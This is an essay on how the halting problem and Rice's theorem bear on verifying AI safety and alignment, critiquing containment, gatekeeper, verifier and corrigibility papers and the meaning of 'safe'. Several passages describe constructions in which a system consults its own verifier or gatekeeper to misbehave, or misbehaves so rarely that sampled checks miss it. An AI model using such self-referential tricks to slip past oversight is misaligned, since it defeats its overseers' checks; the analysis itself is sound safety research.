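# What undecidability results about AI verification imply about the meaning of "safe" and "aligned"

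## Halting, Rice's theorem and the question about meaning

Undecidability results are theorems in computability theory showing that no computer program can answer certain questions correctly in every case. The best known are the undecidability of the halting problem, which grew out of Alan Turing's work of 1936, and Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues from the halting problem that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will harm people. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues from Rice's theorem that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning roughly that it behaves as people intend.

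If these arguments are correct, no program can sort all systems into safe and unsafe ones. The word "safe" may then lose some of its meaning, or it may mean what it always meant while people merely lack a tool for the sorting. Which is true depends on exactly what the theorems rule out, and they rule out less than readers often think.

### Programs and decision problems

A program is a finite text of instructions. Given an input, such as a number or a piece of writing, it either stops after finitely many steps and returns an output, or runs forever. Each program therefore computes a function from inputs to outputs, called a partial function because some inputs may produce no output. Different programs can compute the same function. For example, one program may add two numbers digit by digit, while another reaches the same sum more slowly by counting up one at a time.

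A program is a text, so another program can take it as input. Compilers and virus scanners do this, and so would a verifier for AI systems, a program that takes a description of a system and returns a verdict on whether the system has a given property.

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked of every member of an infinite family of inputs, such as "Is this number prime?" asked of all whole numbers. The problem is decidable if a single program halts with the right answer on every input, and undecidable if no program does. Primality is decidable because a program can try every possible divisor. The newsletter essay *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* points out that one working program is enough to show that a problem is decidable, whereas a proof of undecidability has to rule out every possible program.

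### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for every program p and every input x, whether p eventually stops when it runs on x. Waiting for p to stop does not solve the problem. If p stops, we have the answer, but if it has been running for a year, it may still stop tomorrow. Some endless runs are easy to detect. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) note in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that a repeating loop can be recognized when it occurs. The difficult cases are runs that never stop and never repeat.

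The proof that no program solves the problem takes a few lines. Suppose that somebody offers a program `halts(p, x)` and promises that it always returns the right answer. Anyone can then use it as a part of another program:

```
q(p):
    if halts(p, p) = yes:
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

The program q takes the text of a program p, calls `halts` to find out whether p would stop when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. (A program can run on its own text, just as a word counter can count the words in its own source file.) Suppose q is run on its own text. If `halts(q, q)` returns yes, q loops forever, so the answer is wrong. If it returns no, q stops, so the answer is wrong again. If it returns nothing, it has failed to decide whether q stops. The argument doesn't depend on how `halts` works, so it rules out every candidate.

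Textbooks usually credit this result to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor the argument above in it. Turing's machines run forever by design, and one question he did prove undecidable is whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. The logician Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis first used the name "halting problem" in print in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since the printing problem and the halting problem are almost the same. One can alter any program to print a special symbol just before it stops.

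### Rice's theorem

Halting is one of infinitely many undecidable properties of programs. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on the input-output function that a program computes, so two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated it for the sets of numbers that programs produce as output. Later authors usually state it for the functions that programs compute.

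The proof reduces the halting problem to the problem of checking some non-trivial semantic property. This means it gives a recipe for turning each question about whether a program halts into a question about whether a program has the property, so that answering the second question also answers the first. Any program that could decide the second problem could therefore decide the halting problem too.

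Assume that a program `has_property` decides B. Consider a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that it lacks the property. Since the property is non-trivial, some other program has it; call that program `good`. The following program would then solve the halting problem:

```
halts(p, x):
    write the text of a new program t:
        t(n):
            run p on x          # discard the result
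            return good(n)
    return has_property(t)
```

If p stops on x, then t gets past its first line and computes the same function as `good`, so t has the property. If p runs forever on x, then t never returns anything on any input. It computes the same function as the program that always runs forever, so it lacks the property. `halts` can therefore determine whether p halts on x by writing out t's text and passing it to `has_property`, without ever running t. Since no program solves the halting problem, `has_property` cannot exist. If the always-running program has the property, the same construction works with a program that lacks it in place of `good` and with the final answer reversed.

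A program has the property "ever prints 7" if it halts with output 7 on at least one input. This property is semantic because it depends only on the function the program computes, and non-trivial because some programs have it and others do not. In the proof, `good` can be the program that returns 7 on every input. The new program t then has the property exactly when p halts on x, so a method that could always detect the property could also be used to decide halting.

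Rice's theorem does not apply to the property "has fewer than 100 lines", which a program can decide by counting. The property is not semantic, because adding 200 blank lines to a short program changes the answer without changing the function the program computes. The reduction also fails, because the length of t depends on the length of p and can't be used to determine whether p halts. Gumbau Mezquita excludes the same kind of property, using the example of a machine whose description has at most 100 states.

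Rice's theorem also doesn't cover the property "stops within ten steps on this input", a less obvious exclusion that the essay on undecidability mentions. This property describes how a program runs, but it isn't semantic in the theorem's sense, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function even if only the fast one finishes within ten steps. A checker can decide the question by running the program for ten steps. "Semantic" is therefore narrower than "about behaviour" in the everyday sense, and anyone who wants to apply Rice's theorem to a behavioural property has to show that the property depends only on the function the program computes.

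Considering only programs that stop on every input makes some properties decidable, but Rice proved that it doesn't help with properties of the set of outputs. For any program p and input x, we can write a program that takes a number n, runs p on x for n steps, and returns 7 if p has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always stops, and it returns 7 for some n exactly when p halts on x. Whether a program ever returns 7 is therefore undecidable even for programs that always stop. Whether such a program returns 7 on input 0 is decidable, because we can run it on 0 and read the output.

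A verifier is *sound* if it never passes a system that lacks the property, and *complete* if it never rejects a system that has it. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless, and one that passes everything is complete. Rice's theorem rules out, for any non-trivial semantic property, a verifier that is sound, complete and certain to return a verdict on every program. Without the guaranteed verdict, a verifier that checks whether a program prints 7 on some input can be both sound and complete. It runs the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and passes it as soon as a 7 appears. If the program never prints 7, the verifier runs forever.

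### One program for all cases, or some method for each

Everything so far concerns a single program that would have to handle an infinite family. Written out, with D ranging over candidate deciders, the undecidability of a property comes to this:

- For every program D, there is a program p on which D fails to give the right answer.

People often hear something much stronger:

- There is a program p on which every program D fails to give the right answer.

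The two sentences differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is", much as "every lock has a key" differs from "one key opens every lock". The stronger sentence is false. The weaker one is true because, for any particular p, either a program that always returns "yes" or one that always returns "no" gives the right answer.

For example, suppose a program goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, says in effect that this program never stops. The conjecture was still open in September 2026, when the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version, in which the two numbers need not be prime but must each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Even while nobody knew whether the program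 halts, one of the two constant programs was giving the correct answer.

But a correct answer without a reason is no use to a mathematician or a safety engineer, who needs a proof or some other method that people have grounds to trust. The undecidability of halting doesn't rule out such a method for the Goldbach program, and another for the next program, each built on its own ideas. Rice made this point in the original paper, after restating the theorem as the absence of any "effective general method": "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Alfonseca and colleagues include a similar caution about halting in their list of terms. Whether a fixed set of axioms can prove every true answer is a separate question, since it concerns single sentences and what follows from those axioms.

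It also matters that a decision problem is defined over infinitely many programs. For any finite list of programs, however long, a program with the right answers stored in a table decides the question. People will only ever build finitely many AI systems, so such a table exists for "ever prints 7" across all of them. Nobody has that table, and the theorem doesn't show how hard it would be to fill in. Decidability is therefore a poor guide to what people can find out, because a decidable question may be impossible to answer in practice, while an undecidable one may be easy to answer for every program that anyone cares about.

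### Content, extension and vagueness

The *content* of a concept is what must be true of a thing for the concept to apply, as distinct from how anyone finds out whether it applies. Scales are one way to find out whether a person "weighs more than 80 kilograms", but what that concept requires would stay the same if every scale broke. The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it is true of. Concepts with different contents can have the same extension. In a village raffle, for example, "holder of ticket 114" and "winner of the first prize" may both be true of one person and nobody else.

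A word is *vague* if it has borderline cases, where knowing all the other facts does not settle whether the word applies. "Bald" is the stock example. *Vagueness* (Varzi 2003) uses Picasso as a clear case of a bald man and the Count of Monte Cristo as a clear case of a man who is not bald. Competent speakers hesitate over men in between, since neither the concept nor the way people use it specifies an exact number of hairs. The phrase "has an even number of hairs on his head" is different, because a full count would settle whether it applies, but might still leave "bald" unsettled. This is so even though hardly anyone could check the even-number claim by looking, and for most people nobody ever will check it. Borderline cases do not make a word useless. LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* uses the name "line-drawing fallacy" for inferring "there is no difference between them" from "there is no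 sharp line between these".

A statement is *indeterminate* if there is no fact of the matter about whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* opens with a riddle that gives a good candidate. If someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, has that person decapitated him? Knowing more anatomy would not settle the question. Many philosophers think that statements about borderline cases are indeterminate, but epistemicists disagree. Their position, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), is that "bald" has a sharp boundary which nobody can locate, so "this man is bald" is true or false even in a borderline case, and people simply don't know which. Calling a word vague therefore doesn't settle whether any statement that uses it is indeterminate.

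### What the theorems might show about "safe"

A proof by Rice's theorem that "safe" is undecidable already treats the word as having an exact extension. The theorem, as mathematicians ordinarily read it, concerns a property that each program either has or lacks, and the reduction works only because the constructed program t definitely has the property in one case and definitely lacks it in the other. This makes it awkward to conclude from undecidability that "safe" has no definite extension, or has less content than people supposed. That conclusion also needs a premise that computability theory does not supply, namely that a concept has content only to the extent that people can check whether it applies. Philosophers have defended serious versions of that premise.

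On a more modest view, the theorems limit what procedures can check but don't change the concepts being checked. Few people would call "ever prints 7" obscure, yet no program can determine, for every program, whether it is true. If "safe" resembles "ever prints 7", then we lack only a general way to check for it. But in ordinary use "safe" has borderline cases, much as "bald" does, and a theorem about exact properties cannot make a vague word exact. The modest view is right that undecidability doesn't make a concept unclear, but it doesn't show that "safe" was clear to begin with.

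The theorems may also help to identify which concept somebody has in mind. Suppose an engineer calls a system safe if it gives an acceptable reply to each of 5,000 test questions within a minute, and a program can tell which replies are acceptable. That property is decidable. A theorist who calls a system safe only if it gives no unacceptable reply to any possible question means a different property, and Rice's theorem applies to it, provided that "unacceptable" is exact and depends only on the question and the reply. The two can disagree about whether a program checks safety without either being wrong about any system. Rice's theorem also implies that if a checker returns the right verdict on every program, and passes some programs and fails others, the property it checks is not semantic, whatever people call it.

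## The arguments that no program can verify safety or alignment

Several researchers have used the halting problem and Rice's theorem to argue that no program can verify whether AI systems in general are safe or aligned. Most of these arguments describe a system that misbehaves exactly when some other program halts. They differ in what they assume about AI systems, what they count as harm or alignment, and how much they conclude.

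### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues write about superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than the best human minds. They call such a system containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Their argument that no strategy can do this runs as follows:

1. There is a program `HarmHumans()` that harms people and finishes in finite time.
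2. Running a program T on an input I harms nobody as long as the run has no contact with the outside world.
3. To contain a program R that receives the input D, people need a procedure `Control(R, D)` that lets R run on D if and only if the run harms nobody. `Control` in turn needs a procedure `Harm(R, D)` that always returns the right answer about whether the run does harm.
4. The program `HaltHarm(T, I)` runs T on I and then runs `HarmHumans()`. It harms people exactly when T halts on I, so `Harm` would solve the halting problem. Therefore `Harm` cannot exist.
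5. A superintelligent program can simulate every program on every input, and its language includes `HarmHumans()`. (The paper labels this Assumption 2.)
6. Therefore no procedure can contain a superintelligence.

The `HaltHarm` step is correct. It is the reduction behind Rice's theorem, with `HarmHumans()` in place of the program `good`. Alfonseca and colleagues add that `Harm` would have to simulate the whole run of R on D in isolation. The proof doesn't use that claim, and a checker can often avoid the simulation. For example, if the text of R contains no call to `HarmHumans()` and no means of producing one, the checker can pass R after reading it.

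The description of `Control` uses the words "if and only if", so it has to stop every harmful run and also allow every harmless one. The theorem doesn't rule out controls that meet only the first requirement. A control that stops everything is easy to write and never lets harm through. Alfonseca and colleagues consider a physical version, an AI sealed in a Faraday cage (an enclosure that blocks radio signals), and object that people would lose the benefits of the system. Many less restrictive controls allow a large class of runs known to be harmless and stop the rest. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case people must accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", and with a cautious control every one of those errors can be a false alarm.

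A cautious control always refuses some harmless program. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out how large that program has to be. In the paper, a gatekeeper decides which of an AI assistant's programs may run, and no program may ever perform a certain forbidden operation. If the gatekeeper's rulebook takes n bits to write down and never admits a program that breaks this rule, then it fails to admit some harmless program of about n bits. This program searches for the rulebook's permission to run it and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds that permission. Since the rulebook never admits a program that breaks the rule, the search never succeeds, and the program remains harmless. A longer rulebook can admit this program, but it will fail to admit another harmless one.

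Pérez-Acle also points out that watching a program run is enough to catch any violation of a rule of the form "never do this", but no amount of watching can clear every program that obeys the rule. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that harm is an explicit operation, so a monitor could let any program run and block `HarmHumans()` when the program calls it, without predicting anything. Such a monitor isn't a `Control` procedure in their sense, because it lets harmful programs start. It also wouldn't help against harm that nobody recognizes as it happens, such as a persuasive message whose effects appear a month later, but their model doesn't include such harm.

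The argument's weakest step is from arbitrary programs to superintelligence. For example, a system could simulate any user-supplied program in a sandbox and print the result. The language it is written in could have a harmful command that the system's own code never calls and never lets simulated code call. This system would meet both conditions of Assumption 2 and harm nobody on any input, so a checker that always returns "no harm" would always be right about it.

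To prove that harm is undecidable for a particular system, one needs a procedure that turns any program T and input I into an input on which the system does harm exactly when T halts on I. Such a procedure exists if the system obeys the request "run this program, and when it finishes, do this damage", but the ability to run any program is not enough by itself.

### The reply from Cambridge

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk on 25 February 2021, objects that engineers don't need to check arbitrary programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Engineers have also formally verified a whole operating system, which means proving mathematically that it meets a specification. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every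 mathematical statement. Roman Yampolskiy, who is otherwise pessimistic about controlling AI, had already written in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the containment proof holds "only for arbitrary programs".

This objection is right about the logic of the theorem, but a problem about one fixed program can still be undecidable if the program's input varies. The proof uses a single program, `HaltHarm`, and varies only its input. Similarly, an interpreter runs whatever script a user gives it, and no checker can determine, for every script, whether the interpreter will delete a certain file.

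In this case, CSER also argues that designers could build an AI system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a capable system would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil, rubber and strict discipline is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that although people could carry out any program by hand, the ones they do carry out follow some logic, and hardly anyone calls people unpredictable in principle.

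This reply works against the paper because Alfonseca and colleagues need every superintelligent system to run arbitrary programs, so one possible design that doesn't is enough to refute their claim. The reply is less reassuring about the systems people actually build. Pérez-Acle describes a gatekeeper because current AI agents write code and submit it for execution, and an agent with a general programming tool can run any subroutine it can write. Anyone who relies on this reply has to restrict the tool or the harmful operations it can reach.

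CSER also claims that programs whose outcomes are unpredictable in principle take deliberate effort to write. Pérez-Acle found some support for this in simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to consult their own gatekeeper, and concluded that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. But random programs are a poor model for a capable system that has a reason to get past its gatekeeper. CSER grants that AI systems may be too complex to predict in practice, even though no theorem rules out predicting them, and calls their unintended consequences "a great potential source of risk".

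### Undecidability when the standard is fully given

Undecidability can be proved without leaving a term like "harm" undefined. Alfonseca and colleagues never say what `HarmHumans()` does, but *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proves undecidability using a judge function, a program that takes an input and an output and always returns whether the output is acceptable. Writing a judge that captures what people value is the problem of *outer alignment*. Whether a given system satisfies the judge on every input is the problem of *inner alignment*. Melo and colleagues assume the outer problem is solved and ask only about the inner one.

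They require the judge to accept at least one output for every input, and to reject at least one output for some input. Call the rejected pair `i_bad` and `o_bad`. Now suppose that a verifier V takes the code of any system, together with the code of the judge, and always returns the right verdict. A system can then consult V about itself. In simplified form, the system looks like this:

```
m(i):
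    verdict = V(text of m, text of judge)
    if verdict = aligned and i = i_bad:
        return o_bad
    else:
        try outputs one after another
        return the first that judge accepts for i
```

If V returns "aligned", then m gives an unacceptable output on `i_bad`, so the verdict is wrong. If V returns "misaligned", then m gives an acceptable output on every input, so the verdict is wrong again. The search in the last two lines always ends, because the judge accepts something for every input. (A program can reconstruct its own text, as programmers show with "quines", programs that print their own source code.)

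This argument assumes that the judge works perfectly. V still cannot establish, for every system, that the judge would approve of the output on each of infinitely many inputs.

Melo and colleagues then describe a case where the problem is decidable. An ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed number of arithmetic steps, so it always halts. If its inputs are exactly L bits long, there are 2^L of them, and a checker can run the network on each one and apply the judge to the result. Each extra bit doubles the number of runs. With L = 300, which is less than forty characters of plain text, there are about 2 × 10^90 inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

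They infer from this example that a guarantee of halting makes alignment and other properties decidable, which is too strong. Whether a program returns 7 on some input is undecidable even for programs that always halt. Alignment can likewise be undecidable for a system that always answers but accepts texts of any length. The network can be checked because it always halts and its inputs have a fixed length.

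An AI agent may call a language model in a loop that never ends, so Melo and colleagues propose a global counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. The counter also has a benefit they don't credit it with, which is that it leaves only finitely many cases to check. An agent that stops after a million steps, for example, can read at most a million symbols of input. They also recommend building systems from parts already proved aligned, rather than checking arbitrary systems afterwards.

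### Reading a system and querying it

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, adds the requirement that a verifier be *tractable*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the system. Agarwal argues for a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, although any two of these are possible together. For example, a verifier that passes every system is complete and tractable, while some exhaustive solvers are sound and complete but may take exponential time.

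The paper has two theorems, which it calls barriers. The semantic barrier is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem implies that no such verifier exists. For feedforward ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying them against certain specifications is NP-complete. No method is therefore fast on every case, provided that P ≠ NP, the standard assumption that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no fast general method for finding them. Agarwal states the result for any non-trivial alignment property, which is too broad. For example, "gives an acceptable answer to input 0" is a non-trivial semantic property, but running the network once is enough to check it, given a fast way to judge whether the answer is acceptable.

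The statistical barrier is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. A verifier can try only finitely many inputs in limited time. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same outputs on all of them. The verifier must give both systems the same verdict, so it either passes the misaligned system or rejects the aligned one.

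Agarwal illustrates this with a family of tiny systems. Each system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, meaning it returns 1 on at least 95% of the range. The system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same answers from both.

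But the example is a counterexample to the theorem. Under Agarwal's definition, a verifier receives the system itself and is allowed time that depends on the length of the system's parameters, so it may read them. A verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and fast for the entire family. The error in the proof is the step from "both systems give the same outputs" to "the verifier returns the same verdict", which is valid only if the verifier has access to nothing but outputs.

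A verifier that can only query the system can still classify every system here but one, if it has the definition of "aligned". A query at x = 0.05 returns 1 for θ = 0.04 and 0 for θ = 0.06. It misclassifies only the system with θ = 0.05, which is aligned but returns 0. If parameters have at most two decimal places, a query at 0.055 classifies that system correctly too. Agarwal also derives a lower bound on how many aligned systems a verifier must reject, but the derivation sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has chosen its queries. That verifier lacks the definition of "aligned", so its failures don't show that alignment is hard to check with the definition.

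The statistical argument does apply to outsiders. A customer who can question a model but not inspect it cannot certify from finitely many answers how it will respond to all other questions, unless they also know something about how it works.

Agarwal's trilemma does not need the second theorem, because "if sound and complete, then not tractable" already rules out having all three properties. It is logically equivalent to "if sound and tractable, then not complete". The statistical argument was meant to give an independent reason for the trilemma, one that would hold even if P = NP. It gives no such reason for verifiers that can read a network's parameters, because if P = NP, a program could read the parameters and quickly answer the questions that Katz and colleagues proved NP-complete.

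Agarwal also reports an experiment with a small trained network that has two inputs and 32 hidden units. The property to verify was that the output stays at or above 0.5 across a square region of inputs. The verifier was interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of numbers through the network to compute a guaranteed lower limit on the output. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive at 64% and above, which Agarwal takes as confirmation of the theory. However, this method reads the network's parameters, so the argument about queries doesn't explain the result. The method's loose estimates could explain it. The network's output surface has at most 529 flat pieces, the largest number of pieces into which 32 straight lines can cut a plane, and a program can find the lowest point of each piece exactly. The property may also be false on the full region, since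 the network reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points.

### Finite memory

The undecidability proofs assume machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. A checker can therefore decide whether it halts by running it for 2^M steps, because if it hasn't stopped by then, it never will. Agarwal accepts this point for deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, and treats NP-hardness as the relevant result for them.

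*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) makes the same contrast precise for transformer encoders, networks related to those behind today's language models. Whether a given encoder accepts at least one input text is undecidable in general. The problem becomes decidable for a class of encoders that store each number in a fixed number of bits. It is then in NEXPTIME, a complexity class that includes problems no program can solve in less than exponential time.

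Melo and colleagues answer the finite-memory objection by arguing that checking a computer would require a much larger one, which would itself need a still larger one to check it, and so on. This overstates the memory required. To follow a single run of a machine with M bits of memory, a checker needs M bits to store the machine's state and about M more to count the steps, or roughly twice the machine's memory. The real problem is time, because the checker may have to step through every possible state. For a machine with one megabit of memory, less than a typical photograph takes up, the number of states has 301,030 digits. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest that finiteness should count only when the number of cases is manageable, and give 2^80 as an example. Even that is generous, since checking 2^80 cases at a billion per second would take about 38 million years.

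A time limit has a similar effect. Pérez-Acle proves that every rule becomes decidable if it covers only the first T steps of a run, but that any checker that is always right must run for nearly T steps on some program. That may be acceptable for one program and one input, since it amounts to running the program once in advance. It is infeasible if the checker must do this for every input the system might receive.

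*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. Roughly, a corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown by humans. The paper also claims that over a short fixed horizon, a randomized program can decide this question in polynomial time. That is doubtful, because the paper's definition of safety requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero. An agent could draw 100 random bits and misbehave only if they solve a certain logic puzzle. If the puzzle has one solution, sampled runs will almost never show the misbehaviour, and deciding whether such a puzzle has any solution is an NP-complete problem. Sampling can still usefully show that violations within the horizon are rare.

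Gumbau Mezquita responds to the finite-memory objection differently. Exhaustive search can decide whether a single finite system in a fixed environment is safe, though the problem can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Chess, for example, has roughly 10^44 positions, far too many to search. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita applies this theorem to self-modifying systems, which may pass through many configurations. So even if every possible configuration is finite, no general procedure can certify safety across all of them.

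This is a fair objection to the view that finiteness makes universal checking possible. But like the undecidability of halting, it doesn't rule out proving a particular statement about all finite structures, such as that every nonempty finite queue has a last person. A designer may still be able to prove that one safety property holds in every configuration of one system.

The finite-memory objection is therefore correct about undecidability in the strict sense, but checking can still be infeasible in practice. The hardness results that apply instead concern worst cases, so a particular system may be much easier to check than the worst case.

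### From "no general checker" to "alignment is impossible"

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) draw a much larger conclusion in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in *PNAS Nexus*. They state that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable" and that attempts to enforce uniform alignment are "futile". They recommend a population of AI agents with different goals that keep one another in check.

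*Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* proves that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it *converges*, meaning that its output for each input eventually stops changing as the agent changes through training or adaptation. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues describe an agent that simulates a program M on an input x. The agent's outputs become constant if M halts and keep changing if M runs forever, so deciding whether every such agent converges would solve the halting problem. The proof is correct, but convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, because an agent can keep finding new ways to be helpful or settle on the same harmful reply.

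The supplement then calls steering an AI system "equally impossible for exactly the same reason" as predicting it. But people can often control what they can't predict. No program can predict, for every program, whether it will stop, yet anyone can make a program stop by shutting it down after ten minutes. Similarly, if an engineer froze every agent's outputs after a million updates, all the agents would converge, including those whose behaviour nobody could have predicted without the freeze.

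The undecidability of alignment doesn't imply that no system can be aligned. If no system could be aligned, alignment would be decidable, because a checker that always returned "not aligned" would always be right. Rice's theorem applies to alignment only if at least one program is aligned. For example, a program that searches for an output that Melo and colleagues' judge function accepts, and then returns it, is aligned by their definition. They also say explicitly that undecidability doesn't prevent people from building a provably aligned AI system.

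The narrower claim that no *highly capable* system can be aligned avoids the contradiction, but it needs an argument that capability brings misalignment with it. Neither the undecidability of convergence nor the experiments in the main paper provide one. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten ethical debates with commercial and open models and analysed 1,029 comments. The commercial models mostly kept their positions when a human challenger tried to shift them, which the paper attributes to the developers' guardrails. If that is right, the developers did steer the models to some extent.

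Press accounts have repeated the broader conclusion. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) opens with the claim that perfect alignment is "mathematically impossible", but later refers to "perfect guaranteed alignment". These claims differ because a system may be aligned without anyone being able to guarantee it. Coverage of the containment paper was similar. The headline of the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* is about control in general, while the text explains that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would harm the world.

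The text of *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) is more careful than its title. It cites Agarwal and Alfonseca and colleagues under the claim that alignment is not solvable, but then says that the computational limits are general worst-case results and that restricted systems or properties may be easy to verify. However, it misdescribes the containment theorem as showing that no program can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. The theorem is about predicting an entire run in advance, and its proof defines harm as a named command, which is easy to recognize at runtime.

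### What the proofs take "harm" and "aligned" to mean

Each of these arguments requires a definition of good or bad behaviour before anything can be proved. The definitions vary considerably, and each leaves some question about values for others to answer.

| Source | What counts as harmful or aligned | What remains for others to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Harm is whatever `HarmHumans()` does | Which acts harm people |
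| Pérez-Acle | A program is safe if it never performs one forbidden operation | Which operation to forbid |
| Melo and colleagues | A system is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input | How to write the judge |
| Agarwal | A system is aligned if its score reaches a set threshold | How to define the score and where to put the threshold |
| Gumbau Mezquita | A system is aligned if the function it computes belongs to a chosen set | Which set to choose |
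| Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues | The proof concerns agents whose outputs settle down | How stability relates to human values |
| *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* | Catastrophic behaviour is any violation of the listed conditions for corrigibility | Whether those conditions rule out everything that people would call a catastrophe |

Gumbau Mezquita has the most permissive definition, under which any set of computable functions counts as an alignment property, except the empty set and the set of all computable functions. "Returns 7 on some input" is therefore an alignment property, and alignment is undecidable for the same reason that this property is. The proof uses no fact about human values. Agarwal requires a score with an exact mathematical definition, but the score need not be computable. Both take for granted that alignment depends only on the function a system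 computes, which people may well dispute.

Großmann treats the question of definition separately, first arguing that human intentions and values do not define a single stable target, because people disagree and change their minds, possibly under the influence of AI itself. The paper then considers computational limits for cases where somebody has specified what the system should do.

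## How an undecidable property differs from a vague one

Rice's theorem is about sets of functions, so anyone who applies it to alignment has to say which set the word "aligned" picks out. This suggests an argument that undecidability results presuppose content:

1. Rice's theorem applies to "aligned" only if the word picks out a definite set of functions.
2. A word that picks out a definite set of functions has content.
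3. Therefore, anyone who uses Rice's theorem to prove that alignment is undecidable has already granted that "aligned" has content.

Agarwal requires an alignment score to be "mathematically defined, though not necessarily computable". This specifies what alignment is but leaves open whether any program can compute it.

The argument has two weaknesses. The first is that people can assume a claim in order to refute it. A critic could suppose that "aligned" picks out a set, derive that the set is undecidable, add the premise that a word has content only if people can check whether it applies, and conclude that "aligned" has no content. This reasoning is consistent, but its conclusion doesn't follow without the premise about checking.

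The other weakness is that step 1 is false. A word with many borderline cases does not refer to a definite set, or at least not to one that anybody can identify, yet a version of the theorem still applies to it.

### Two clear cases are enough

The containment proof by Alfonseca and colleagues relies only on clear cases of harm and harmlessness. Their program `HaltHarm` runs some program T in isolation and then calls `HarmHumans()`. If T never stops, `HaltHarm` computes forever without contact with the outside world, which is clearly harmless. If T stops, `HaltHarm` attacks people, which is clearly harmful. The proof doesn't depend on whether a run that gives somebody poor investment advice or hurts their feelings counts as harmful, so a reader who thinks that no fact settles that question can accept every step.

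Agarwal's proof also doesn't depend on the exact threshold. It uses one system that outputs 1 on every input and another that outputs 0 on every input. Agarwal's example counts a system as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, but the first system would still count as aligned, and the second still wouldn't, if the threshold were 99% or 50%. Someone who finds every particular threshold arbitrary can still agree that alignment is undecidable for each of them.

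A sharpening of a vague word is an exact definition that agrees with all its clear cases. Suppose that one program is clearly safe and another is clearly unsafe, and that each is clear because of the function it computes, so any other program computing the same function is equally clear. For any verifier that always returns a verdict, we can write a program m that runs the verifier on m's own code, as in the proof by Melo and colleagues. If the verifier passes m, then m behaves exactly like the clearly unsafe program, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the clearly safe one. The verdict is wrong either way, and because m always computes the same function as one of the two clear cases, it is wrong on every sharpening of "safe".

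So "safe" is undecidable however people settle its borderline cases, and the proof doesn't settle them. Letting the verifier answer "borderline" doesn't help either. If the verifier gives that answer about m, then m behaves like the clearly safe program, so the answer is wrong. The proof also holds even though the boundary between clear and borderline cases is itself unclear, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness, because it uses two cases that can be as far from any boundary as we like.

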